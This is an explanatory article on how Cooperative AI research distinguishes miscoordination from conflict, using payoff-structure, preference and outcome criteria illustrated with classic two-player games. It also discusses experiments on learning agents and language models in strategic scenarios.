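# Defining multi-agent miscoordination and conflict: game structure, agent preferences or observed outcomes

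## Failed interactions between agents, and the game theory needed to describe them

Miscoordination and conflict are terms for interactions that leave several agents worse off than they needed to be. Researchers use both in Cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems and the people and organisations they act for can improve their joint welfare. They also use a more general term, cooperation failure, for agents missing gains that were jointly available, whatever the reason. Roughly, miscoordination occurs when agents want to work together but fail to, and conflict occurs when agents work against each other. Researchers use different tests to distinguish the two, so the same failed interaction can count as miscoordination under one test and conflict under another.

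Suppose two people want to have lunch together on Thursday, and each leaves the arrangements to an AI scheduling agent. Each person is their agent's principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf it acts. One agent proposes a café near its principal's office, and the other proposes a noodle bar across town, near its own principal's office. Each rejects the other's proposal and repeats its own. They have not agreed by Thursday, so the lunch does not take place. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) includes scheduling meetings in its opening list of cooperation problems, along with highway driving, commerce and peace.

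A failed interaction between agents can be classified as miscoordination or conflict by three different criteria. The structure criterion classifies the failure by the payoffs that someone writes down for the situation before anyone acts. The preference criterion classifies it by whether the agents actually want the same outcomes. The outcome criterion classifies it by the result, usually by whether every agent could have done better. All three use a few concepts from game theory.

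### Games, payoffs and equilibria

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of all players' actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent these preferences. In Osborne's basic version, only the order of payoffs matters, so payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 mean only that the player likes the third outcome best and the first least. When players randomise, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, because each player weights every payoff by its probability.

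Even then, one player's numbers are not comparable with another's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, suggest thinking of the payoffs as money in different currencies with unknown exchange rates. Adding them up is then meaningless, but some outcomes can still be compared. For example, 10 units of one currency and 3 of another are worth more than 9 and 3, whatever the exchange rate. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes some player better off and nobody worse off, and the efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, for example when one player takes everything.

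A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for every player, since improving on it may require several of them to change together.

Game theorists also sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules: both are fine if both keep left or both keep right, and neither cares which. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long survey of the ways groups of AI agents can fail, uses the example of a prize to show that players in symmetric positions need not have a common interest. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win are in symmetric positions but rank the outcomes in opposite order, whereas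 two teammates who win it together or not at all have a common interest.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, the usual example, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Every outcome of a constant-sum game is efficient because the players have no joint gain to miss. *Multi-Agent Risks* therefore leaves these games out of its account of failed cooperation.

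Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. An example is two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

### Five small games

Much of the argument about miscoordination and conflict relies on a handful of two-player games. In the table, the payoffs for Pure Coordination and Bach or Stravinsky come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). The other three sets come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing catastrophic cooperation failures among advanced AI systems. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. N marks a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and E marks an efficient outcome.

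| Game (first action / second action) | Both choose the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both choose the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination (A / B) | 1, 1 (N, E) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (N, E) |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach / Stravinsky) | 3, 2 (N, E) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 (N, E) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | −1, −1 (E) | −3, 0 (E) | 0, −3 (E) | −2, −2 (N) |
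| Chicken (swerve / drive on) | 0, 0 (E) | −1, 1 (N, E) | 1, −1 (N, E) | −10, −10 |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 3, 3 (N, E) | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 (N) |

Pure Coordination has two equally good equilibria, and the players only need to choose the same one. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they fail to coordinate half the time.

Bach or Stravinsky adds a disagreement, because both players would rather meet than not but each prefers a different concert. Besides the two equilibria in the table, there is a third in which both players randomise. Shoham and Leyton-Brown find it by working out which probabilities would leave the other player indifferent. If the row player picks Bach with probability *p*, the column player expects 2*p* from Bach and 3(1 − *p*) from Stravinsky, and these are equal at *p* = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the column player picks Stravinsky with probability 3/5. The two then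 end up at different concerts 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than the 2 that either would get by meeting at the other's favourite concert.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Two rational players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium and its only Pareto-inefficient outcome.

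In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In the equilibria without randomising, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Clifton points out that the drivers can still crash, either because they randomise or because they aim for different equilibria. With these payoffs, each driver in the randomising equilibrium goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

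In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Both like sharing the stag best, and hunting it together is an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Although the hunters agree on the best outcome, this is not a common-interest game by the strict definition, because they rank some of the other outcomes differently. If only one hunts a hare, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each would rather be the one hunting the hare.

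Clifton groups the last three games as social dilemmas, with a definition from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache that separates two reasons for not cooperating. Write *R* for each player's payoff when both cooperate and *P* for when both defect; *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating against a defector. Greed is *T* − *R*, and fear is *P* − *S*. A game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if greed or fear is positive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both equal 1. In Chicken greed is 1 and fear is −9, because the worst thing to do against a driver who will not swerve is to drive on as well. In the Stag Hunt greed is −1 and fear is 1: a hunter has no reason to desert a loyal partner and good reason to desert a disloyal one. (Clifton's numbers for Chicken in fact meet the third condition only as a tie, since 2*R*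 and *T* + *S* are both zero.)

This analysis takes the payoffs as given, but it is easy to write down the wrong ones. Osborne raises this problem for laboratory experiments, where the experimenter pays subjects according to a payoff table and has to assume that they care only about their own money. Suppose two subjects face the Prisoner's Dilemma above, in dollars, and each cares about the other's dollars as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth −2 to both of them, defection by one of them −3 to both, and mutual defection −4 to both. They are playing a common-interest game in which cooperating is always best, even though the experimenter wrote down a Prisoner's Dilemma. The structure and preference criteria agree as long as the written payoffs match what the players want, which they do not in this case.

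### Schelling's range from coordination to conflict

Game theory took shape in the 1940s around games of pure conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling complained that the theory had produced good advice for such games but little for wars, strikes, negotiations or traffic jams, where the parties also depend on each other. He proposed treating the zero-sum game (a constant-sum game whose total is zero) as one end of a range. At the other end he put the game of "pure collaboration", in which the players win or lose together.

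Schelling illustrated the range from pure conflict to pure coordination with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win whenever they pick the same station, it is pure coordination. If both win by picking the same station, but Holmes gains more at one and Moriarty more at another, the game is mixed and has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. Only the payoffs differ between these versions. In all of them, each man has to guess what the other expects him to do. Schelling therefore insisted that pure coordination is a proper game of strategy, at a time when a leading textbook dismissed the case of coinciding preferences as trivial.

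Schelling also gave a test for any two-player payoff table, which plots each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict the points lie along a falling line, and in a common-interest game they lie along a rising one. In a mixed game, at least one pair of points falls and at least one pair rises. In Chicken, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1) all lie on a falling line, and only the crash at (−10, −10) makes the game mixed. One added outcome can also make a common-interest game mixed. If a partner can threaten to sabotage the joint effort unless paid, the threat adds a point off the rising line, and Schelling counted the result as a mixed game. He called such games "mixed-motive", meaning that the players are partly partners and partly competitors.

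Schelling's informal experiments suggested that people are rather good at coordinating when their interests align. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes a game in which two people each name a positive integer and win if they name the same one. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but most people say 1. Schelling called such conspicuous solutions focal points.

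Cooperative AI research adopted Schelling's range with little change. Dafoe and colleagues cite him for their division of interests into common, mixed and conflicting. They also make a version of the same complaint, that AI research became famous for its work on chess, Go and two-player poker, which are all games of pure conflict. By their rough keyword count, such games accounted for 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers and 2% of those in economics papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of its introductory curriculum, sorts settings into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive.

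### "Coordination problem" in everyday speech

Outside this literature, people use "coordination problem" for nearly all of these games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Farnam Street, a popular website on decision-making, calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a coordination failure, and Conceptually's *Coordination Problems* gives it as an example. *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes (an older name for Bach or Stravinsky) as kinds of coordination problem. Its example of the Battle of the Sexes is a group of friends who all want to party together, but some would rather go to Alex's house and others to Beth's. This resembles the case of the two scheduling agents.

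The post defines a coordination problem as one that a coordinated group would probably solve but individuals left to themselves probably would not, so the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. But this definition depends on whether acting together would solve the problem, and leaves open whether the parties want the same thing. The Interfluidity blog post *The real prisoners' dilemma* objects to the usage for this reason, arguing that most of what people call coordination failure comes from diverging interests. In the dilemma itself, prosecutors create the prisoners' predicament by deliberately separating them.

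Stastny and colleagues use a narrower, technical definition of a coordination problem: a game with several efficient equilibria, which the players will miss if they disagree about which one they are playing. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not qualify because its only equilibrium is inefficient. In LessWrong's reference page *Coordination / Cooperation*, Ruby likewise classifies it as a cooperation problem, where the obstacle is the temptation to gain at the group's expense.

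The distinction affects whether communication helps. In Pure Coordination, one message is enough, because once an agent announces its choice the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie or deviate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shoham and Leyton-Brown note, talking beforehand changes nothing for rational players, because defecting is still better for each of them whatever the other has promised. Human subjects don't always defect. Osborne cites experiments in which 29% to 70% of subjects defected when they could talk face to face, compared with 50% to 94% in two experiments where subjects met a series of different opponents for very low stakes. The designs differ too much to compare these figures directly, and Osborne suspects that subjects in some of the experiments had preferences other than those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

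Political scientists have already had this argument. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised a "mistaken tendency" to treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the one problem of collective action, and showed that the two kinds of game call for different international institutions. Yet their payoff tables can be very similar. An encyclopedia entry, *Coordination Failure*, turns a coordination game into a Prisoner's Dilemma by changing two cells, and the same can be done to the Stag Hunt above. If the payoff for chasing a hare while the partner waits for the stag rises from 2 to 4, each hunter does better by chasing a hare, whatever the other does.

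## Classifying by the payoff structure of the game

Dafoe and colleagues classify games by how the players' payoffs change relative to each other from one outcome to another. They take their classes from Schelling: pure common interest, mixed motives and pure conflicting interest.

To show how rare pure conflict is, they consider games with two players and two actions each, in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties. The "overwhelming majority" of the 144 such games contain some common interest. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Swapping the names of the row actions, the column actions or both gives another table for the same game, so each game has four tables and there are 576/4 = 144 games. In pure conflict, the column player's ranking must be the reverse of the row player's, which leaves 24 tables, or 6 games. In pure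 common interest, the rankings must be identical, which also leaves 6 games. The other 132 games, about 92%, have mixed motives.

Pure conflict is rarer still with three or more players, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating against another. Even with two players, adding a single action can remove pure conflict. Suppose the only possible outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 1), with Ann's payoff listed first and Bob's second, so their interests are opposed. If Ann can also give Bob 2 of her 10, both prefer the resulting (8, 2) to (0, 1), and the game has mixed motives.

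These classes describe situations, and a situation of any class except pure conflict can end well or badly for everyone. Nor does the class reveal what went wrong. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this, without drawing the moral, in four small games that all meet their definition of mixed motives:

- Two researchers choose between problems C and D. One wants to work on C in any case, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this and picks D, they get 0 and 0.5 instead of 1 each. Knowing the colleague's preferences would have been enough.
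- In the Stag Hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough, but an announcement is, because a hunter who says "stag" has every reason to follow through.
- In Chicken, the other driver can pretend not to have heard an announcement. A credible commitment to drive straight on works better.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does.

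### Coordination problems and bargaining problems

Stastny and colleagues further divide coordination problems, which have several efficient equilibria, into two types. In a pure coordination problem, the players have identical interests over those equilibria, while in a bargaining problem, their principals have conflicting preferences over them. A bargaining problem is a "mixed-motive coordination problem" in which everyone wants to reach some efficient equilibrium but they disagree about which one.

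Pure Coordination is the original example of a coordination problem, and Bach or Stravinsky is the original example of a bargaining problem. Under the same definitions, Chicken is also a bargaining problem, since each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. The Stag Hunt has only one efficient equilibrium, so, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not a coordination problem. This is awkward because Dafoe and colleagues call the Stag Hunt a coordination game.

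The symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), is a relatively easy bargaining problem. The players can toss a coin that both can see and expect 2.5 each, which is optimal under every impartial rule for ranking outcomes. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on an asymmetric version, in which meeting at the Bach concert is worth 4 to the row player and 1 to the column player, meeting at the Stravinsky concert is worth 2 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing.

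Suppose the players use a coin that sends both to Bach with probability *p* and both to Stravinsky otherwise. The row player expects 2 + 2*p* and the column player 2 − *p*. Three common rules, called welfare functions, then give three different answers:

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum, 4 + *p*, which is largest at *p* = 1. The players should always choose Bach.
- Egalitarian welfare is the smaller of the two payoffs, 2 − *p*, which is largest at *p* = 0. They should always choose Stravinsky.
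- Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains over missing each other, (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*². This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert. They should toss a fair coin.

Two companies could each adopt a defensible rule, train their agents on it separately, and find that the agents fail to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Welfare functions can still rule out some equilibria. For example, no impartial welfare function picks payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10).

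However, whether a game counts as asymmetric depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling the column player's numbers leaves that player's preferences unchanged, even over gambles, but the concerts are now worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). This makes the game symmetric, and the fair coin is the obvious solution. Maximizing the product of the payoffs selects the coin in either version, while the results of maximizing the sum or the minimum change with the units. The disagreement therefore arises only if the principals compare one player's payoffs with the other's. People do make such comparisons, so the problem is real, but it comes from their ideas of fairness, which are not in the payoff table.

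### Experiments with learning agents

Stastny and colleagues tested whether bargaining problems are harder for learning agents. They trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from separate training runs, as would happen if two companies deployed their systems independently. One of their algorithms, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's own learning affects its partner's. The other, a version of tit-for-tat, learns to maximise a chosen welfare function together with its partner and punishes a partner who deviates.

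In two of the four environments, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents have an incentive to cheat but there is one obvious way to cooperate. Players in the Coin Game collect coins on a grid, gaining 1 for any coin and losing 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. The other two environments are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game, and the other is a modified Coin Game in which players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefits one player more than the other. Each remaining coin is available to only one player. Each pair's score runs from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions used.

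In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both used the same welfare function, and much worse if they used different ones. In the modified Coin Game, two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82, and two agents that penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The low score presumably occurs when the disadvantaged player is the one that penalises inequality. It takes extra coins to even things out, and its utilitarian partner wrongly treats this as cheating and punishes it.

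An agent avoids most of these failures if it accepts either welfare function and switches when its partner seems to be following the other one. Making the utilitarian agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making its partner flexible raised it to 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up following the welfare function of any partner that refuses to switch.

These results support the distinction between bargaining problems and other games, since the same algorithms handled the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the pairings that scored 0.12 and 0.95 had identical payoffs, so the payoff structure can only be used to identify where this kind of failure is possible. The agents were also small neural networks with full knowledge of each other's rewards, and the researchers discarded utilitarian agents that had shifted to the egalitarian solution during training.

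### A benchmark for language models

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They had the language model GPT-5.1 search the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository for risks that involve several parties acting strategically. It selected 604 and marked which of six standard games each could fit, giving 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story with payoffs for each pair. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. After filtering for realism and correct structure, 1,535 stories remained.

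Each of 15 models read the story from both sides and recommended an action for each side, with no communication between the two. The main measure, utilitarian accuracy, is the share of stories in which the two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff.

Cobben and colleagues also classify failures by game. They describe poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as problems with conflict, and poor results in Battle of the Sexes (Bach or Stravinsky) and the Stag Hunt as coordination failures. The table compares this grouping with the labels that follow from the other two sets of definitions.

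| Game | Stories | How payoffs move together | Type of coordination problem | Benchmark's view of the incentives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 180 | Common interest | Pure | Aligned | 0.80 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | Mixed motives | Bargaining | Aligned | 0.47 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | Mixed motives | None | Aligned | 0.57 |
| Chicken | 379 | Mixed motives | Bargaining | Conflicting | 0.77 |
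| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | Mixed motives | None | Conflicting | 0.47 |

The other 28 stories come from No Conflict, a game included as a sanity check. The models' average accuracy was 1.00 on that game and 0.61 overall. Most of the models date from 2025, including Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 from the end of that year, but a few, such as GPT-4o, are older. The scores are therefore for systems about a year old or older.

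The three classifications differ most on Battle of the Sexes. Cobben and colleagues count its incentives as aligned because both players gain from meeting, while Stastny and colleagues count it as a bargaining problem because the players disagree about where to meet. This disagreement seems to matter, since accuracy fell from 0.80 in Coordination to 0.47 in Battle of the Sexes, slightly below the 0.50 that two players would get by tossing separate coins. Part of the models' success in Coordination came from choosing whichever option the story listed first. In a version with the payoffs shown, shuffling the options lowered the models' score by 10.5 percentage points from 85%.

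The effect of a remedy also depends on the game. Letting the players exchange messages improved overall results on the benchmark, but in Chicken it raised the share of crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often drove straight on when they had learned that the other side would swerve.

Yet models behaved very differently in games with the same structure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, accuracy ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.98 for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the models saw only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, they reached the equilibrium of mutual defection 91% of the time, but when they also saw the stories, both players cooperated in 47% of cases.

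### One risk, three games

The strategic risks fitted 3.01 games each on average. GPT-5.1 matched 501 of the 604 risks to the Prisoner's Dilemma and 485 to the Stag Hunt, so it matched at least 382 (63%) to both. An announcement can solve a Stag Hunt but not a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so for most of these risks the description is not enough to tell whether communication would help.

The instruction to "be generous about game fit" probably inflated this figure. GPT-5.1 also received only each risk's category, subcategory and description, and more detail about who can do what might have ruled out some of the games. Still, people often have only a short description in words when they first ask whether a risk is one of miscoordination or conflict.

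Once the payoffs are written down, the label is easy to check. Cobben and colleagues ran a script that confirmed the right order of payoffs in 1,530 of the 1,535 stories. Two people who read a sample of 30 stories without the payoffs agreed on the game in 26. This is an advantage of the structure criterion, which requires no access to the agents' reasoning and no record of what they did. But GPT-5.1 wrote each story to fit a particular game, so these checks cannot show that the game was right for the underlying risk.

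The classification of a game can depend on how the modeller defines the actions, as with the two scheduling agents that failed to arrange a lunch. Suppose lunch is worth 3 to the person whose favourite restaurant they choose, 2 to the other, and nothing to either if it does not happen. If the actions are "café" and "noodle bar", this is Bach or Stravinsky. But the modeller could equally well call the actions "insist" and "give way". If one agent insists and the other gives way, they get 3 and 2, and if both insist they get nothing. If both give way, they might toss a coin and expect 2.5 each. Each agent's payoffs then have the same order as in Chicken: insisting while the other gives way (3), both giving way (2.5), giving way alone (2) and both insisting (0).

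In both versions, each agent held out for its own restaurant, but the benchmark classifies the failure as miscoordination in the first and conflict in the second. The definitions of Stastny and colleagues handle this case better, because both versions are bargaining problems under them.

Under those definitions, though, a game's classification can depend on the number of rounds. A single Prisoner's Dilemma is not a coordination problem, but suppose the players repeat it indefinitely, with the payoffs used earlier (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator if only one defects). They could both cooperate in three rounds out of four and let the column player alone defect in the fourth. The row player would average −1.5 and the column player −0.75, both better than −2. The reverse arrangement favours the row player. Patient players can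 sustain either pattern by threatening to defect forever after any deviation, and no other pattern would give both players more. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the repeated game a bargaining problem, although Stastny and colleagues treat it as having a single obvious way to cooperate.

### Bargaining and enforcement as stages

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to match international problems to two-by-two games. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that asking which game a case resembles had led researchers into endless disputes about what states prefer and what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given setting. Researchers also disagreed about how to group the games. Stephen Krasner, for example, put Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma, while most game theorists treat it as a coordination game with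 conflicting interests.

Fearon's main objection to choosing between a coordination problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma was that most attempts at cooperation involve both. There are usually many possible versions of a treaty, and the parties prefer different ones, so they must first bargain. Once they have agreed, each may be tempted to cheat, so they must then enforce the agreement.

His model has two states and two possible deals, *x* and *y*. State 1 gets *x* or *y* per unit of time, and state 2 gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Since *x* is larger than *y*, state 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*. Each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and meanwhile they pay costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit of time. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agreed deal sets the payoffs for cooperating. A cheater gains *a* per unit of time until the other side notices, after which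 both defect forever. The rate at which the states discount the future is *r*, so a low *r* means patient states. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay before agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Suppose the deals are *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4, each state loses 0.2 a year while holding out, a state gains 2 a year by cheating, and the other side takes a year to notice. In Fearon's model, both deals are then enforceable as long as the discount rate *r* is below about 0.32. At *r* = 0.5, a state does better by cheating, so neither deal would last. At *r* = 0.3, both deals would last, and the expected delay before agreement is about seven months. At *r* = 0.03, the deals are even easier to enforce, but the expected delay is more than five and a half years. States that care more about the future value the better deal more, so they are willing to hold out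 longer for it.

This makes it risky to infer the problem from where cooperation broke down. If the states expect any deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and the talks may drag on without result. An observer would see a failure to agree on terms, although the underlying problem is enforcement.

Fearon's argument counts against giving each case a single label, but not against using payoffs, since he too writes down a payoff structure for each stage. The natural reply is to apply the payoff criterion to one stage at a time. Fearon also accepts that issues differ in their details. Air traffic rules, for instance, largely enforce themselves once everyone has agreed on them. An agreement about the lunch probably does too, since neither person gains by going to the wrong restaurant, so only the bargaining stage matters.

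### Measuring how far interests conflict

Another response is to replace the labels with a scale, since a tiny change in payoffs can change a game's label. Under the definitions of Stastny and colleagues, a game with two equilibria, both with payoffs (1, 1), is a pure coordination problem. Changing the payoffs to (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) makes it a bargaining problem, even though each player gains only 0.01 from getting its preferred equilibrium.

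The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest in 1967 and developed it in a 1970 book. The measure is the share of joint demands that two players cannot both obtain, where each player can demand anything between their payoff without an agreement and their best possible payoff. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, gives a formula for games in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. The formula divides each player's loss from accepting the other's favourite equilibrium instead of their own by that player's gain from their own favourite over no agreement, then multiplies the two fractions to get the score.

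In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, each player loses 1 by giving way and gains 3 from their favourite concert, so the score is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The asymmetric version scores 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. Pure Coordination scores 0, and the game with payoffs of 1.01 scores about 0.0001. Doubling one player's payoffs doesn't change the score, because it doubles both the loss and the gain.

The score for Chicken is harder to accept. With a crash at −10, each driver loses 2 by giving way and gains 11 over crashing, so the score is 4/121, or about 0.03. That is less than a third of the score for choosing a concert. Hausken objects that the score falls as the outcome without agreement gets worse. On Axelrod's view, people with a lot to lose have more reason to settle. Hausken replies that someone who loses nothing by holding out will hold out, and that an opponent who knows this will give way, so there is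 no fight. Hausken's own measure rises as the outcome without agreement gets worse, but it gives the maximum score to every symmetric game of this type, whether the players disagree over a penny or a trillion dollars, so it cannot separate Chicken from Bach or Stravinsky.

Axelrod also expected more conflict of interest to produce more conflictful behaviour, other things being equal. If the players' payoffs are their rankings from 1 to 4, Hausken calculates a conflict-of-interest score of 4/9 for Chicken and 1/9 for Battle of the Sexes, yet the models in the benchmark did much better in Chicken. This is only weak evidence against Axelrod, because two drivers can both swerve without agreeing on anything, while two concert-goers have to pick the same concert. But it suggests that opposed interests are only part of what makes an efficient outcome hard to reach.

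A numerical score still depends on the modeller's choices. If each driver's payoff from a crash in Chicken is −2 instead of −10, the order of the payoffs stays the same, but the score rises from 4/121 to 4/9. Someone who disputes the crash payoff can at least put in another number and see how much the score changes.

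## Classifying by what the agents want

A payoff table usually records something countable, such as money, points or finished tasks, but the agents may care about something else. The preference criterion therefore classifies an interaction by how the agents rank its outcomes. The resulting label can differ from the one based on the table, even when every number in it is correct.

Social psychologists use two tables for this reason. *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships* (Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues, 1997) describes a theory that Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published in 1978. In this theory, people start with "given" preferences, which reflect only their immediate self-interest. They then consider other things, such as a partner's wishes, the future of the relationship or even a desire to hurt the partner, and form the "effective" preferences that guide what they do. Someone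 who dislikes the theatre may go happily to a play because their partner wants to see it. The table of given preferences shows a clash of interests that may be absent from the table of effective preferences.

The economist Jörgen Weibull made a similar distinction for laboratory experiments in *Testing game theory* (2000). He defines a game protocol as the possible moves, what each player knows when moving, and the material consequences. It becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. Experimenters control the protocol, but they usually have to guess the preferences.

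In Weibull's example of a small bargaining experiment, a proposer can split a sum of money equally, which ends the game, or offer the responder 10% and keep 90%. The responder can accept the 10% or reject it, in which case both get nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder will accept 10% and the proposer will therefore offer it. In real experiments of this kind, many proposers offer much more and many responders reject small offers. Researchers at first took this as evidence against game theory. Weibull replied that the results refute only a combination of assumptions about what the players want, what they know and whether they act on it. If the responder would rather have nothing than accept 10%, then even a selfish proposer who knows this should split the money equally. Each player could rank the three possible endings in six ways without ties, so the same protocol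 could be any of 36 games.

### Altruism and spite

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much difference preferences can make. Suppose each player values an outcome at their own payoff plus *w* times the other's. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is worth −1 − *w* to each player and mutual defection −2 − 2*w*. Cooperating alone is worth −3, because the defector's payoff is 0. Defecting alone is worth −3*w*.

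- If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when −1 − *w* > −3*w*, so when *w* > 1/2.
- If the other player defects, cooperating is better when −3 > −2 − 2*w*, so again when *w* > 1/2.

Cooperating is therefore the better choice when *w* is above one half, whatever the other player does. At *w* = 1 the players have a common interest, like the experimental subjects who cared equally about each other's money. If they both defect anyway, they have made a shared mistake, which counts as miscoordination under the preference criterion.

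When *w* is between one half and one, the label fits less well. At *w* = 3/4, defecting alone is worth −2.25 and cooperating alone −3, so each player would rather be the lone defector than the lone cooperator. Their interests are therefore not identical, and a strict preference test classifies mutual defection as conflict, even though each player had sufficient reason to cooperate.

The economist Amartya Sen had already studied how changing preferences affects the dilemma. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, introduced two games in a discussion of how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes the first, the isolation paradox, as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In the second, the assurance problem, he says a player does best by cooperating if everyone else cooperates and by defecting otherwise. Someone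 who gets a "warm glow" from cooperating may therefore face an assurance problem where a selfish person would face an isolation paradox.

For two players, Sen's assurance preferences rank the outcomes in the same order as the payoffs in the Stag Hunt. Sen also described "other-regarding" preferences, which rank mutual cooperation first, then cooperating alone, then defecting alone, then mutual defection. In the example above, a weight between 1 and 2 produces this ranking. No weight produces the assurance ranking, because cooperating becomes better against a defector at the same weight as against a cooperator.

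People with assurance preferences can still fail to cooperate. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that each wants to cooperate only if the other does, so if they choose in secret, knowing that they share this preference gives neither a reason to cooperate.

Adding a weighted payoff is only one way to change preferences. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) lists five orientations from Kelley and Thibaut's tradition, each with its own formula. The table applies them to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The labels in the last column follow from the preference criterion and are not from the paper.

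| What each player maximises | Both cooperate | Cooperating alone | Defecting alone | Both defect | Label for mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | Conflict |
| The other's payoff | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Conflict |
| The sum of the two | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | Miscoordination |
| Own payoff minus the other's | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | No failure |
| Equality (minus the gap between them) | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | No failure |

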